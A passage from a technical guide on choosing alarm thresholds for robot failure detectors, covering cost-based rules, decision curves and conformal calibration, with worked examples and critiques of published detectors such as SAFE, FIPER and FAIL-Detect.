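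C_stop × [πd + (1 − π)f] + C_miss × π(1 − d),

where π is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. The cost is lowest at the point where the slope of the ROC curve, meaning the gain in d for a small increase in f, equals

[(1 − π)/π] × [C_stop / (C_miss − C_stop)].

For a 2% base rate and costs of 1 and 40, the required slope is 49/39, or about 1.26, so each extra percentage point of false alarms must bring at least 1.26 points of detection. Moving from the strict setting to the original one adds 25 points of detection and 8 points of false alarms, a slope of 3.1, which is well above the requirement. Moving on to the loose setting adds 20 points of each, a slope of 1, which is too low. When failures are rare, the required slope is steep, and the best threshold usually lies near the left-hand end of the curve, where there are few false alarms.

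The slope rule works even if the failure score is not a probability, because it needs only the two rates at each threshold. Elkan describes classifiers that rank cases correctly but give probabilities too close to 0 or 1, and suggests finding the best threshold empirically. The software library scikit-learn has a tool that searches for the threshold with the lowest business cost. Its documentation extends the method to card fraud, where the cost depends on the size of each payment. A robot's operator could similarly make the cost depend on the value of the object in the gripper. If the search uses laboratory episodes, they need to be weighted to match the failure rate in service. Otherwise the tool will choose a threshold suited to a site where half of all attempts fail.

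F1 ignores costs, so it can rank a constant alarm first. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati et al., 2026) tested detectors on a real robot arm running the VLA π0. A rule that predicted failure every time had an F1 of 0.73, while the SAFE detector averaged 0.41 over nine threshold settings and the best of the new versions averaged 0.58. At the ten-arm site, with the cost of a miss set at 40, the constant alarm would cost more than having no alarm.

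### When a stop does not avert the failure

An alarm may come after the dish has broken, or the stop may leave the robot in a position from which it can't finish the task. Let s be the share of the cost of a failure that a stop avoids, averaged over failing episodes. The robot should then stop when

p > C_stop / (s × C_miss).

If a stop avoids only half the cost of a failure, the threshold doubles from 2.5% to 5%. The ten-arm alarm still costs 110 units in stops and 320 in missed failures, but the 12 detected failures add 12 × 0.5 × 40 = 240. The total is 670, compared with 800 without the alarm. If a stop avoids less than about 23% of a failure's cost, the alarm costs more than it saves.

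An operator cannot work out s from the detection rate, because s depends on when the alarm comes. It might be 0.9 for a detector that warns before the robot drops the dish and close to zero for one that warns afterwards. The operator can estimate s by going through recorded failures and judging what a stop at the moment of the alarm would have saved in each one.

A response that costs less than a stop can justify an alarm at a lower probability of failure. Suppose a remote worker can check the robot's camera while the robot continues, at a cost of 0.2 units, and always recognises a coming failure in time to stop it. The check is worthwhile when p × (40 − 1) > 0.2, which means p is above about 0.5%. The site could therefore use two thresholds, one for asking a person to look and another for stopping without asking. The assumption that the worker is always right is optimistic, and becomes less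 realistic as the number of checks grows.

### When the costs are uncertain

Few operators know whether a missed failure costs 20 stops or 80. A cost curve shows whether the difference matters. Its horizontal axis combines the base rate and the cost ratio into one number,

x = π(C_miss − C_stop) / [π(C_miss − C_stop) + (1 − π)C_stop].

The horizontal axis gives the share of the total possible cost of mistakes that comes from missed failures. The vertical axis gives the cost of the mistakes the alarm makes, as a share of the same total. Each alarm setting is a straight line from its false-alarm rate on the left to its miss rate on the right. The line for the ten-arm alarm runs from 10% to 40%. The line for having no alarm runs from 0% to 100%, and the line for stopping every episode runs from 100% to 0%.

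The ten-arm alarm's line is the lowest of the three when x is between 0.14 and 0.69. At a 2% base rate, this range corresponds to cost ratios from about 9 to 111, so a manager who can't decide between 20 and 80 can keep the alarm either way. The graph also helps when the base rate is uncertain. At a cost ratio of 40, the alarm beats both alternatives for base rates from about 0.4% to 5.5%.

The choice between settings is more sensitive to the cost ratio. Of the strict, original and loose settings in the table, the original has the lowest cost for ratios from about 17 to 50, so it would be the right choice at a ratio of 20 but not at 80.

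Decision-curve analysis approaches the problem from the other side. It comes from medicine, where a doctor might find it easier to state the probability of cancer that would justify a biopsy than to price a missed cancer. For a robot, the equivalent question is how many needless stops a manager would accept to prevent one failure. An answer of 39 implies a threshold probability t of 1/40, or 2.5%. The net benefit of an alarm is then

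true alarms per episode − false alarms per episode × t/(1 − t).

For the ten arms, the net benefit is 0.012 − 0.098/39, or about 0.0095. The alarm is worth as much as one that catches 9.5 failures per 1,000 episodes with no false alarms. Each caught failure saves a net 39 units, so the total saving is about 370 units, as before. A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of values of t, with lines for never stopping and always stopping. People who disagree about t can use it to check whether their values lead to different decisions about using the alarm.

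A third approach is to cap the rate of one error and minimise the other. In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023) limit the miss rate and then try to keep false alarms low. They give missed dangers priority because a needless warning may only be inconvenient, while a miss can be catastrophic. This reasoning is persuasive for one of their two applications, a system that warns a human driver, because the driver can ignore a false warning. It is much less persuasive for a humanoid that might fall when it stops.

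Any cap still implies a judgement about how many extra stops are worth accepting to catch one more failure. Suppose the operator of the ten arms insists on a miss rate of no more than 20% and therefore chooses the loose setting. Compared with the original setting, this adds 200 stops per 1,000 episodes and catches 4 more failures, which is 50 extra stops for each extra failure caught. If that trade-off seems unreasonable, the cap is probably wrong.

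### Injury and separate thresholds

Many people would object to including injury in this calculation at all. If C_miss includes a price for a crushed hand, the rule lets the robot keep running when a failure is unlikely enough, because stopping would cost too much production. The rule would also allow more risk in a busier season, when every stop is more expensive.

The usual reply is to give injury its own threshold and protection. The cost rule still sets the threshold for dropped boxes and jammed grippers, but production managers cannot relax the limit on harm to people. *AI robots can go rogue*, an article from the University of Oxford's Oxford Martin School, argues that this protection should not depend on the AI being right. It proposes a physical emergency brake and zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter. This is sound advice for a site with a learned failure detector,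 because an alarm that misses 40% of failures can save money but can't be a worker's main protection from a moving arm. On a humanoid, the emergency brake also needs to stop the robot without making it fall.

With separate thresholds, someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable, because a limit of zero would keep the robot switched off. But separating the thresholds keeps that limit the same when production gets busier.

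Severity also depends on the surroundings. In GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, the University of Pennsylvania roboticist George Pappas gives the example of pouring hot water, which is fine over a mug but dangerous over someone's hand. Even if a detector gives a 1% chance of a spill in both cases, the robot should respond differently.

Even without any risk of injury, a single threshold for all failures can be wrong. If a detector can estimate the probability of each kind of failure, the robot should stop when the expected cost, which is the sum of each failure's probability times its cost, exceeds C_stop. Suppose there is a 1% chance of dropping a box, at a cost of 40, and a 0.2% chance of crushing a product, at a cost of 1,000. The expected cost is 0.4 + 2 = 2.4 units, so the robot should stop. The total probability of failure is 1.2%, so with a single threshold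 of 2.5% the robot would have continued.

If the detector cannot distinguish between kinds of failure, the site can still use different alarm rules in different locations. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* reports results, averaged over five tasks, for its two alarm rules with constant thresholds. Raising an alarm only when both scores crossed their thresholds caught 59% of failures and interrupted 13% of successful runs. Raising one when either score crossed caught 93% and interrupted 57%. If those rates held at a 2% base rate of failure, the more sensitive rule would be cheaper only where a missed failure costs more than about 64 times as much as a needless stop. A missed failure might cost that much beside a shelf of glassware but not beside a bin of cardboard.

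### Alarms only for errors that matter

The failure score can also take costs into account, so that the detector ignores harmless prediction errors. In *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles*, Farid, Veer and colleagues built such a detector for self-driving cars. The car predicts how nearby vehicles and pedestrians will move and chooses the plan with the lowest cost, a number that rises with, for example, the risk of collision and discomfort to passengers. Suppose the car predicts that a nearby vehicle will stay in its lane. If that vehicle turns towards the car, the plan becomes more dangerous and the detector should raise an alarm. If it turns away, the prediction was just as wrong, but the plan is safer than before, so the detector should not raise one.

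The detector samples many possible futures from the prediction system and calculates the plan's cost in each. As events unfold, it compares the actual cost with these predicted costs and raises an alarm if the actual cost ranks near the top, for example if it exceeds 95 out of 100 predictions. The comparison takes less than 0.1 milliseconds because the planner has already done most of the calculations.

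Farid and colleagues tested this on 2,568 short stretches of driving, which they labeled by hand. Only 3.5% contained a prediction error that mattered. At its best threshold, the cost-based detector had a false-alarm rate of 8.4% and a miss rate of 7.9%. A detector that raised an alarm whenever another vehicle or pedestrian did something improbable had a false-alarm rate of 45.9% and a miss rate of 24.5%. At the 3.5% base rate, these figures imply that about 28% of the cost-based detector's alarms would be correct, compared with 6% of the other's. Stopping at every alarm from the cost-based detector would break even if a miss cost about 3.5 times as much as a stop. For the other detector, a miss would have to cost about 18 times as much.

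Farid and colleagues chose as "best" the threshold at the point on the ROC curve farthest from the diagonal, which gives the two error rates equal weight. At a 3.5% base rate, the slope formula shows that this threshold minimizes expected cost only if a missed failure costs about 29 times as much as a needless intervention. A carmaker might well consider a miss far more expensive than that and want a lower threshold.

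Deciding which errors matter was also hard. Farid and colleagues first counted an error as harmful if its actual cost fell in the top 5% of predicted costs, and set a version of the detector to miss fewer than 5% of such errors. It missed 13.9% of the errors that were labeled harmful by hand. The labelers counted more errors as harmful, closer to the top 35%. A warehouse that writes its own cost function should expect a similar gap and check the function against failures that its staff consider serious.

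### The price of waiting

A detector usually becomes more accurate as an episode goes on, but stopping the robot later prevents less harm. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, for example, a detector for unfamiliar observations, used alone, had a balanced accuracy of 67% and raised alarms at 18% of the maximum episode length on average. Waiting until the policy's actions also looked uncertain raised balanced accuracy to 78% but delayed the average alarm to 30% of the maximum length.

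Waiting for more evidence is not always worth the delay. In the same experiments, summing scores from the start of the episode could improve accuracy but made alarms very late, as it did for SAFE. Using only the latest step's score flagged most of the successful episodes and gained little time. Summing scores over the most recent steps balanced accuracy and speed better than either method.

The cost rule can also help decide whether to stop now or wait. Suppose that five seconds into an episode the probability of failure is 4%, and that stopping now would avert 90% of failures. Stopping saves 0.04 × 0.9 × 40 − 1 = 0.44 units on average. By ten seconds, the detector will have more data. In one case out of five the probability will have risen to 16%, and in the others it will have fallen to 1%, which is too low to justify a stop. If a stop at ten seconds still averts 60% of failures, waiting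 saves 0.2 × (0.16 × 0.6 × 40 − 1) = 0.57 units on average, so the robot should wait. If it averts only 40%, waiting saves 0.31 units and the robot should stop at once. Waiting and stopping now save the same amount if the later stop averts 50% of failures.

The probability at five seconds was above the simple rule's 2.8% threshold for a stop that averts 90% of failures, so the rule would stop the robot in both cases. It compares stopping now with never stopping and leaves out the option of stopping later. That option is most valuable while mistakes are easy to undo. It disappears just before an irreversible step, such as pouring a liquid or letting go of a glass, so if the robot can pause safely there, a lower threshold makes sense then than during the approach.

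## Setting a threshold that limits false alarms

In the cost calculation for the ten arms, where a miss cost 40 times as much as a stop, the cheapest of the three settings had a false-alarm rate of 10%. The developer still has to find the threshold that produces this rate on future episodes. Conformal prediction can find this threshold from the scores of successful episodes alone. It makes no assumption about the shape of the score distribution, and it limits false alarms even with a poor detector, although the alarm will then catch few failures.

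### A constant threshold from ranked scores

The procedure for a constant threshold has five steps.

1. Run the robot with the alarm unable to stop it, and collect a calibration set of n successful episodes.
2. Record the highest failure score in each episode.
3. Sort these n scores from lowest to highest.
4. Choose α, the highest acceptable false-alarm rate, and calculate k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
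5. Use the k-th score in the list as the threshold, and raise an alarm whenever a score exceeds it.

Suppose that 19 successful episodes have these highest scores:

0.08, 0.11, 0.12, 0.15, 0.17, 0.19, 0.20, 0.22, 0.24, 0.27, 0.29, 0.31, 0.33, 0.36, 0.40, 0.44, 0.49, 0.58, 0.71.

For α = 10%, k is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th score, 0.58. For α = 5%, k is 19 and the threshold is 0.71.

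The proof needs one assumption, exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration episodes and the new one would not change their joint distribution. Add a new successful episode to the 19. If the 20 episodes are exchangeable and no two scores are equal, the new one is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20. It sets off the alarm only if its score is higher than 18 of the calibration scores, which means that it ranks 19th or 20th. The chance of that is 2/20, or 10%. For any n, the chance of a false alarm is

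(n + 1 − k) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

because k is at least (n + 1)(1 − α). Equal scores can only lower the chance, since a score that merely matches the threshold does not raise an alarm.

The formula uses n + 1 instead of n because the new episode also takes a place in the ranking. The difference matters when n is small. With 10 calibration scores and α = 10%, the formula picks the tenth score. Using the 90th percentile would pick the ninth, and the chance of a false alarm would be 2/11, or 18%.

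### What the guarantee covers

The limit applies to the false-alarm rate per episode, not per time step, averaged over all the calibration sets the developer might have collected. A particular set may contain unusually calm episodes, which makes the threshold too low for as long as it stays in use. If the episodes are independent and the scores are continuous, the false-alarm rate of a threshold at rank k follows a Beta distribution with parameters n + 1 − k and k. The table gives the range that contains this rate in 95% of calibrations for α = 10%.

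| Successful episodes | Threshold | False-alarm rate in 95% of calibrations |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 2nd-highest score | 1% to 26% |
| 50 | 5th-highest score | 3% to 19% |
| 500 | 50th-highest score | 7.5% to 13% |

A manager who wants more assurance can set the threshold at a higher-ranked score. With 50 successes, using the second-highest score keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 10% in about 97% of calibrations. The rate exceeds 10% only if at most one of the 50 scores falls in the top tenth of scores for all successful episodes, which has a 3.4% chance of happening. This higher threshold has an average false-alarm rate of 3.9%, but it will miss more failures.

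The number of successes also limits how small α can be. The strictest threshold available is the highest calibration score, which a new success exceeds with probability 1/(n + 1). A limit of 1% therefore requires at least 99 successes. With fewer successes, k is larger than n, so no score has that rank, and the guarantee holds only if the detector never raises an alarm. In the earlier example with a 2% base rate, half of the alarms would be true if the false-alarm rate fell to about 1.2% and the detection rate stayed at 60%. Calibrating to that false-alarm rate requires at least 81 successes.

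A laboratory may struggle to collect that many successful episodes, but the ten arms at a busy site complete about 588 in an hour. At α = 1%, calibrating on 588 episodes gives a false alarm rate between about 0.3% and 1.7% in 95% of calibrations, if the episodes are independent. Episodes from a single hour come from one shift and involve similar boxes, so they are not an independent sample of a month's work. Collecting the same number over many days is much better.

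The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures. A detector that assigns random scores can meet a 10% limit on false alarms, but it will catch only 10% of failures. Limiting missed failures requires a separate calibration on failed episodes. The guarantee also doesn't ensure high precision, the share of alarms that are correct. If 2% of episodes fail and the false-alarm rate is 10%, even a detector that catches every failure will have a precision of only 17%.

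### A threshold that follows the episode

Many failure scores change during a successful episode. They may be low while the arm approaches an object through empty space and higher while it grasps the object. A constant threshold has to be above the highest normal peak, so a score that is too high for the approach but normal for the grasp doesn't trigger an alarm.

A time-varying threshold, or band, solves this problem by measuring each score against the usual score at that moment. Diquigiovanni, Fontana and Vantini developed the underlying method, functional conformal prediction, for curves of any kind. The developer divides the successful episodes into two groups. The first group provides the average score μ(t) at each time t and a scale s(t), which may vary with time or stay constant. The second group provides the width. For each of its episodes, the developer finds the largest deviation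 above the average,

D = maximum over t of [score(t) − μ(t)] / s(t),

sorts these deviations and takes the one of rank k = ⌈(m + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where m is the size of the second group. If that deviation is h, the threshold at time t is μ(t) + h × s(t). There is no lower limit, because an unusually low score is not a warning.

Suppose successful episodes score 0.1 on average after 5 seconds, 0.3 after 10 and 0.5 after 15, with a constant scale of 1. Nine other successful episodes determine the width. For α = 10%, k is 9, so h is the largest of their nine deviations. Suppose this is 0.15, from an episode that scored 0.65 at 15 seconds. The time-varying thresholds are then 0.25, 0.45 and 0.65, whereas a constant threshold from the same nine episodes would be 0.65 throughout. A failing episode whose score jumps to 0.40 after 5 seconds sets off the time-varying alarm at once, but it sets off the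 constant one only if its score later passes 0.65.

The earlier proof also applies to the band. A score crosses the band during an episode if and only if the episode's D exceeds h, so each episode again reduces to one number, D, and the same ranking argument holds. A constant threshold is the special case where μ(t) = 0 and s(t) = 1.

The scale determines where the band is wide. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses two scales, one constant and one that varies over time. The varying scale is the largest distance at each moment between the average and any episode in the first group, after the most extreme episodes are removed. This makes the band narrow where successful runs resemble each other and wide where they vary. The formula in the paper's appendix subtracts the score from the average, which would measure drops instead of rises. This is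 probably a misprint, and reversing the sign corrects it.

The band needs more data than a constant threshold because the episodes used to compute its average cannot also be used to set its width. If 15 of 50 successful episodes are used for the average, the smallest possible α with the remaining 35 is 1/36, or 2.8%, compared with 2.0% for a constant threshold that uses all 50.

### Detectors trained with and without failures

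Conformal calibration needs no failed episodes, so a detector that also trains without them can be ready before anyone has seen the robot fail. Xu and colleagues built FAIL-Detect for this purpose. It first learns a score from successful human demonstrations, then calibrates a band on successful runs of the robot.

They compared nine scores. The most consistent, logpZO, uses a network trained to turn familiar observations into random noise with a bell-shaped distribution. The score is the squared distance between the network's output and the centre of that distribution, which is usually large for unfamiliar observations. Another good score came from random network distillation, in which one network has fixed random weights and a second is trained on successful data to match its output. The score is the size of the second network's error, which is large on unfamiliar data.

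The tests covered four simulated tasks, including putting a square nut on a peg and passing a hammer between two arms, and two tasks on a real two-armed robot, folding a towel and wiping up a spill. In some simulated runs, the researchers moved the camera up by 10 cm partway through. Balanced accuracy for the best score in each setting averaged about 75% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. A developer who has to pick one score in advance should expect lower accuracy, because the best score differed between settings.

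SAFE instead trains on both successful and failed episodes from many tasks. It is based on the idea that failures in different tasks leave similar traces in the policy's internal features. In *SAFE*'s plots for one model, features from failing episodes of different tasks gathered in the same region, and one episode entered that region when the robot dropped a pot. Besides the version that adds up its score, SAFE has a version that uses a small recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step and outputs a score between 0 and 1.

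Training on failures seems to help on new tasks. On new tasks in simulation, SAFE had an AUROC of 0.78, against 0.71 for logpZO, which the researchers had adapted to use failed episodes too. On the real robot, SAFE scored 0.64 and logpZO 0.52. With an AUROC of 0.64, any threshold will either miss many failures or raise many false alarms. If the scores of failures and successes followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold with a 10% false-alarm rate would catch only about 22% of failures.

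SAFE uses a conformal band calibrated on successful episodes and varies α to show how balanced accuracy changes with detection time. A larger α lowers the band, so alarms come earlier but interrupt more successes. On new tasks in simulation, SAFE had the best combination of accuracy and speed on two benchmarks and roughly equalled the best alternative on two others. With α at 15%, one SAFE detector flagged 40% of failures after just one time step. The robot had barely moved by then, so those alarms must have come mainly from the instruction and the starting scene. Such early alarms are valuable because refusing to start a task is usually less disruptive than interrupting it.

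### Alarms that use two scores

FIPER, the two-score detector in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, uses random network distillation to measure how unfamiliar an observation is. To measure how uncertain the actions are, it samples many possible plans from the policy, divides the space of positions into small cells and calculates the entropy, which measures how evenly the plans spread over the cells. Entropy suits robots better than variance because sensible plans can differ widely. For example, a robot that can pass an obstacle on either side may produce two tight groups of plans, which have high variance but low entropy because they occupy few cells.

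FIPER's standard alarm requires both scores to cross their thresholds. If each threshold limits its score's false alarm rate to α, the combined false alarm rate is also at most α, because every combined alarm is also an alarm from each score. The combined rate will usually be well below α.

The opposite rule raises an alarm when either score crosses its threshold. If each threshold has a false alarm limit of α, the combined limit is only 2α, because the two scores may raise false alarms in different episodes. Giving each score a limit of α/2 restores the overall limit of α. Alternatively, the developer can combine the scores before calibration by dividing each score by a provisional threshold from separate data and taking the larger ratio at each moment. The developer then ranks episodes by their highest ratio.

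ReAP raises an alarm when either of its two scores crosses its threshold. One network scores the current camera image for signs that the task is failing. A second network predicts the image features that the robot's next planned movements will produce, and the detector scores those features in the same way. According to *ReAP*, the first score takes about 10 milliseconds to compute, and the second adds about 14 milliseconds to the time the policy needs.

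Using both scores made alarms earlier. For one policy on LIBERO-10, the average alarm came after 33% of the episode, compared with 45% for the image score alone and 41% for the prediction alone. These averages count a missed failure as an alarm at the end of the episode. Balanced accuracy was 77%, slightly higher than with either score alone. For a different policy on another benchmark, the combined alarm was again earlier, but its balanced accuracy was about one point lower than that of either score. On a real robot, balanced accuracy was 71% for folding cloth, 90% for stacking plates and 80% for picking up cubes. All these figures are averages over values of α from 5% to 25%, so they don't show how any single threshold a site might install would perform.

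### Constant and time-varying thresholds compared

FIPER provides the clearest comparison because it tests three kinds of threshold on the same pair of scores: the constant threshold, the band, and a pointwise threshold calculated separately for each moment. The table gives averages over five tasks and ten values of α from 1% to 10%. The detector raises an alarm only when both scores cross their thresholds.

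| Threshold | Conformal limit per episode | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Average alarm, as share of maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Yes | 59% | 13% | 45% |
| Band | Yes | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Pointwise | No | 91% | 35% | 30% |

FIPER's 91% detection rate came from a pointwise threshold, which limits the share of successful episodes above the threshold at each moment but doesn't guarantee a limit over the whole episode. Different episodes cross the threshold at different moments, so by the end a much larger share have crossed it at least once. In these tests, about a third of successful episodes had a false alarm.

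If 2% of episodes fail and a miss is as bad as 40 stops, these rates imply a loss per 1,000 episodes of about 467 units for the constant threshold, 395 for the band and 433 for the pointwise threshold, compared with 800 for no alarm. The band has the lowest loss of the four when a miss is between about 12 and 50 times as bad as a stop. Above 50, the pointwise threshold has a lower loss than the band despite its false alarms. Its earlier alarms would reduce its loss further if stopping sooner prevented more of the harm.

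In FIPER, the band caught more failures than the constant threshold but did not catch them sooner. But when Xu and colleagues replaced the constant threshold of Agia's plan-disagreement detector with a band, the average alarm came earlier in all eight simulated settings. When the robot had to put the nut on the peg, for example, the average alarm came after 119 time steps instead of 352, while successful runs took 151 steps on average. With the constant threshold, the average alarm came later than the average success in every setting, too late to be of much use. With the band, that happened only in the two settings where the robot had to move a can.

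The band's effect on accuracy was less clear. It scored better in five of the eight settings on what Xu and colleagues call weighted accuracy. This measure adds the detection rate, weighted by the share of episodes that succeed, to the share of successes without an alarm, weighted by the share of episodes that fail. When the robot usually succeeds, the measure therefore depends almost entirely on the detection rate. In the can task with an undisturbed camera, the policy succeeded in 98% of runs, so even a false-alarm rate of 50% would have lowered the result by only one percentage point.

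The two comparisons probably differ on speed because the detectors combine scores over time differently. Agia's detector uses a running total, so a constant threshold works partly as a timer, while FIPER adds up only recent scores. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* also found that running totals did much better on tasks where failed episodes last much longer than successful ones. In an extreme case described in *SAFE*, the LIBERO simulator stops an episode once the robot succeeds but lets a failing one run to the time limit, so a detector that only measured elapsed time would separate the two perfectly. To prevent this, *SAFE* compares the AUROC of all detectors over equal lengths of time.

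A timer is therefore a useful baseline. A developer can calibrate one by ranking the durations of successful episodes and setting the alarm to go off when a new episode lasts longer than the duration at rank k. This timer has the same guarantee as any other conformal threshold. A learned detector adds little if it raises alarms no earlier than the timer at the same false-alarm rate.

These results favour the band for scores that drift or add up over the episode. For a score that stays level in successful runs, a constant threshold is simpler and uses all the calibration data. Plotting the scores of a few dozen successful runs over time usually shows which case applies.

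A band also requires a decision about how to measure time, because three seconds after the start, a fast episode may be grasping an object while a slow one is still approaching it. ReAP considers three ways to align episodes: by elapsed time, by the fraction of the episode completed, and by dividing that fraction into a few stages with one threshold each. It combines each with a pointwise threshold and with a functional band, which gives six variants. Only the bands limit false alarms over the whole episode. The fraction completed aligns slow and fast runs better, but the total length of a live episode is unknown. The developer can use a fixed time limit in place of the total length if calibration uses the same limit.

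### Shortcuts that weaken the guarantee

In FIPER's tests, the constant threshold and the band had false alarm rates of 13% and 16%, above the guaranteed limits, which averaged 5.5%. One likely reason is that at least half of the test episodes in every task had altered objects or starting conditions, so they were not exchangeable with the calibration episodes. Another is that the developers also used the calibration episodes to train the network that recognises unfamiliar observations. They acknowledge that the guarantee strictly requires separate data, but report that reuse worked well in their experiments.

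Reusing training episodes to set the threshold lowers it, because a network makes smaller errors on episodes it has trained on. If those episodes typically peak at a score of 0.3 and equally successful new ones at 0.4, a threshold based on the training episodes will stop too many of the new ones. The published results do not show how much of FIPER's excess false alarms came from this reuse and how much from the altered conditions.

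SAFE has a milder version of the same problem. Its developers used the same set of episodes to choose settings such as the learning rate and to calibrate the band. They chose the settings that best separated successes from failures in that set, so the successful episodes in it probably have slightly lower scores than new ones. The effect is likely smaller than when the network trains on the episodes, but a separate calibration set would remove it.

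Some published thresholds leave out the correction for the new episode. FAIL-Detect, for example, sets the width of its band at the uncorrected 1 − α quantile of the deviations. This makes no practical difference in simulation, where at least 523 successes set the width for one type of policy. But one version of the real spill-wiping task had only 10 successes for setting the width. Taken literally, the formula with α = 10% then selects the ninth-smallest of the ten deviations, which gives an average false-alarm rate of 18%.

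A small calibration set can also make the requested level of α impossible. FIPER had ten successful episodes for each real task, and its published averages cover values of α from 1% to 10%. Under its constant threshold formula, α cannot be below 9.1% with ten episodes, so 10% is the only one of those values that gives a finite threshold. A result at "99% confidence" from ten episodes therefore has no conformal guarantee.

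### Hand-tuned thresholds and calibrated probabilities

A developer can also set the threshold by hand, adjusting it until the alarm works well on past episodes. Unlike conformal calibration on successes, this can take into account failures and how much each kind of error matters. However, the threshold may suit the episodes used for tuning better than later ones. In the earlier example, a threshold just above the highest of the 19 scores gives no false alarms in those episodes, but by the ranking argument the expected rate in future episodes is 5%.

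Conformal prediction still requires judgement, because someone has to choose α. Xu and colleagues tried ten values between 1% and 20% for one of their scores. Weighted accuracy rose from 62% at the lowest value to 76% at the highest when the robot had to put the nut on the peg, but fell from 90% to 79% when two arms had to pass a hammer after the camera had moved. They concluded that no value is best everywhere and recommend a smaller α where false alarms are expensive. A sensible procedure is to estimate the detection rate at several false-alarm rates from one set of episodes, choose the rate with the lowest expected cost given the site's costs and base rate of failure, and then calibrate the threshold on a second set. Trying several values on the calibration set and keeping the one that looks best would amount to hand-tuning the threshold.

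Calibrating the score as a probability can set a lower limit on precision, whereas a conformal threshold sets an upper limit on the false-alarm rate. If the probability is correct at every moment, given everything the detector has observed so far, then an alarm that sounds when it reaches 16% will be right at least 16% of the time. The probability can also be used directly in the cost rule.

However, developers need both failed and successful episodes to check whether predicted failure probabilities are accurate, and they have to correct the probabilities whenever the base rate changes. A conformal threshold is calibrated only on successful episodes. If an improved policy fails in 0.5% of episodes instead of 2%, and its successful runs look the same as before, the limit on the false-alarm rate holds without recalibration, although precision falls because a smaller share of alarms are real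 failures. A developer with few recorded failures can start with a conformal threshold and add probabilities once the site's log contains enough failures to check them.

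## Setting a threshold that also limits missed failures

A threshold computed from successful episodes limits false alarms, but the detector may still miss most failures. The developer can limit the miss rate instead by applying the same ranking argument to failed episodes.

1. Collect M failed episodes and record the highest failure score in each.
2. Sort these scores from lowest to highest.
3. Choose ε, the highest acceptable miss rate, and calculate j = ⌊ε(M + 1)⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down.
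4. Use the j-th lowest score as the threshold, and raise an alarm when a score reaches it.

If a new failure is exchangeable with the M earlier ones, the alarm misses it only if its score is among the j lowest of the M + 1. The chance of that is at most j/(M + 1), which is at most ε.

In the earlier example with 19 successful episodes, a 10% limit on false alarms gave a threshold of 0.58. Suppose that the same detector gives nine failed episodes these highest scores:

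0.26, 0.35, 0.47, 0.55, 0.62, 0.70, 0.78, 0.85, 0.93.

For ε = 10%, j is 1 and the threshold is 0.26. Ten of the 19 successes score above it, so about half of all successful episodes would set off the alarm. The threshold of 0.58 misses four of the nine failures, and no threshold keeps both error rates near 10%.

### Few failures, of many kinds

The rule needs at least 1/ε − 1 failures, which is 19 for a 5% limit and 99 for a 1% limit. If 2% of episodes fail, a site needs about 950 episodes to collect 19 failures and almost 5,000 to collect 99. If only 0.5% fail, it needs four times as many episodes. Collecting failures also means letting them run their course. If a missed failure is as bad as 40 stops, collecting 99 of them is as bad as about 4,000 stops.

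A small calibration set also makes the miss rate uncertain. With 19 independent failures and the threshold set at their lowest score, the miss rate averages 5%, but in 95% of calibrations it is between 0.1% and 18%.

Developers can collect failures deliberately, because the threshold doesn't depend on how common failures are. Luo and colleagues tested this by deleting safe examples from their data, and the miss rate stayed within its limit. But the collected failures have to resemble those that occur in use, which take many forms. In the simulated episodes that Podolinsky and colleagues labeled, the robot handled the wrong object in 37% of failures and knocked over, pushed away or dropped an object in 11%. An alarm could miss every failure in the 11% group and still meet a 20% limit on misses. Setting a limit for each kind of failure requires calibrating on each kind separately, so a 5% limit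 on missed drops requires at least 19 episodes in which the robot drops an object.

### What a limit on misses costs in false alarms

Luo and colleagues used this kind of calibration in two warning systems. One warns drivers that another road user will come too close. An existing model predicts how nearby road users will move, and the score is the predicted distance to them, with anything in the car's path counted as closer. With 50 to 70 unsafe examples from recordings in Boston and Singapore, the miss rate stayed within its limit and the false-alarm rate was well below 1%. The task probably made this easier, since a car that is close now is likely to be close a moment later.

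The other system warns that a robot will fail to pick up an object. Its score is a neural network's estimate of the chance that the grasp will succeed, and the tests used synthetic objects. A 5% limit on misses led to a false-alarm rate of 11%, and a 10% limit led to 4%. If 2% of episodes fail, the 5% limit would add about 70 false stops per 1,000 episodes and catch one more failure than the 10% limit. If a missed failure is as bad as 40 false stops, the 10% limit is the better choice.

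The guarantee holds for any score, but a bad score causes many false alarms. When the researchers replaced the network's estimate with random numbers, the miss rate stayed within its limit, but the false-alarm rate rose to 90–95%. Having too few unsafe examples also raises the false-alarm rate. Luo and colleagues proved that a rule based only on the order of the scores can't guarantee a miss rate of ε from T unsafe examples unless its false-alarm rate is at least 1 − (T + 1)ε. With nine examples and a 5% limit, at least half of all safe episodes would set off the alarm. In their experience, about 1.5/ε − 1 examples are enough for good results, or 29 for a 5% limit.

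A person can supply the failures by watching the robot and stopping it when it looks unsafe. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, tried this with quadcopters (small four-rotor drones). Their detector records the drone's state, such as its position and speed, at the moment a simulated flight becomes unsafe. In a new flight, it measures the distance from the current state to the nearest recorded unsafe state and subtracts the distance to the nearest state from a safe flight, so a low result means danger. To set the threshold, the method scores each unsafe state against the other unsafe states and ranks the results. It can therefore use every failure both to build the detector and to calibrate it.

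In one simulation, the drone's controller did not know where the obstacles were and crashed in 52% of flights. Feldman and colleagues collected 25 crashes, enough to set the miss limit as low as 1/26, or 3.8%, but they set it at 20%. At that limit, the guarantee is that on average at most 0.2 × 52%, or about 10%, of flights crash without a warning. In 50 test flights where any alarm would end the flight, 4% crashed. An alarm that ended every flight would have prevented all the crashes, so this result means little without the false-alarm rate. They plot the false alarms as curves without stating a rate, but the curves show that using both safe and unsafe states gave fewer false alarms than using either kind alone.

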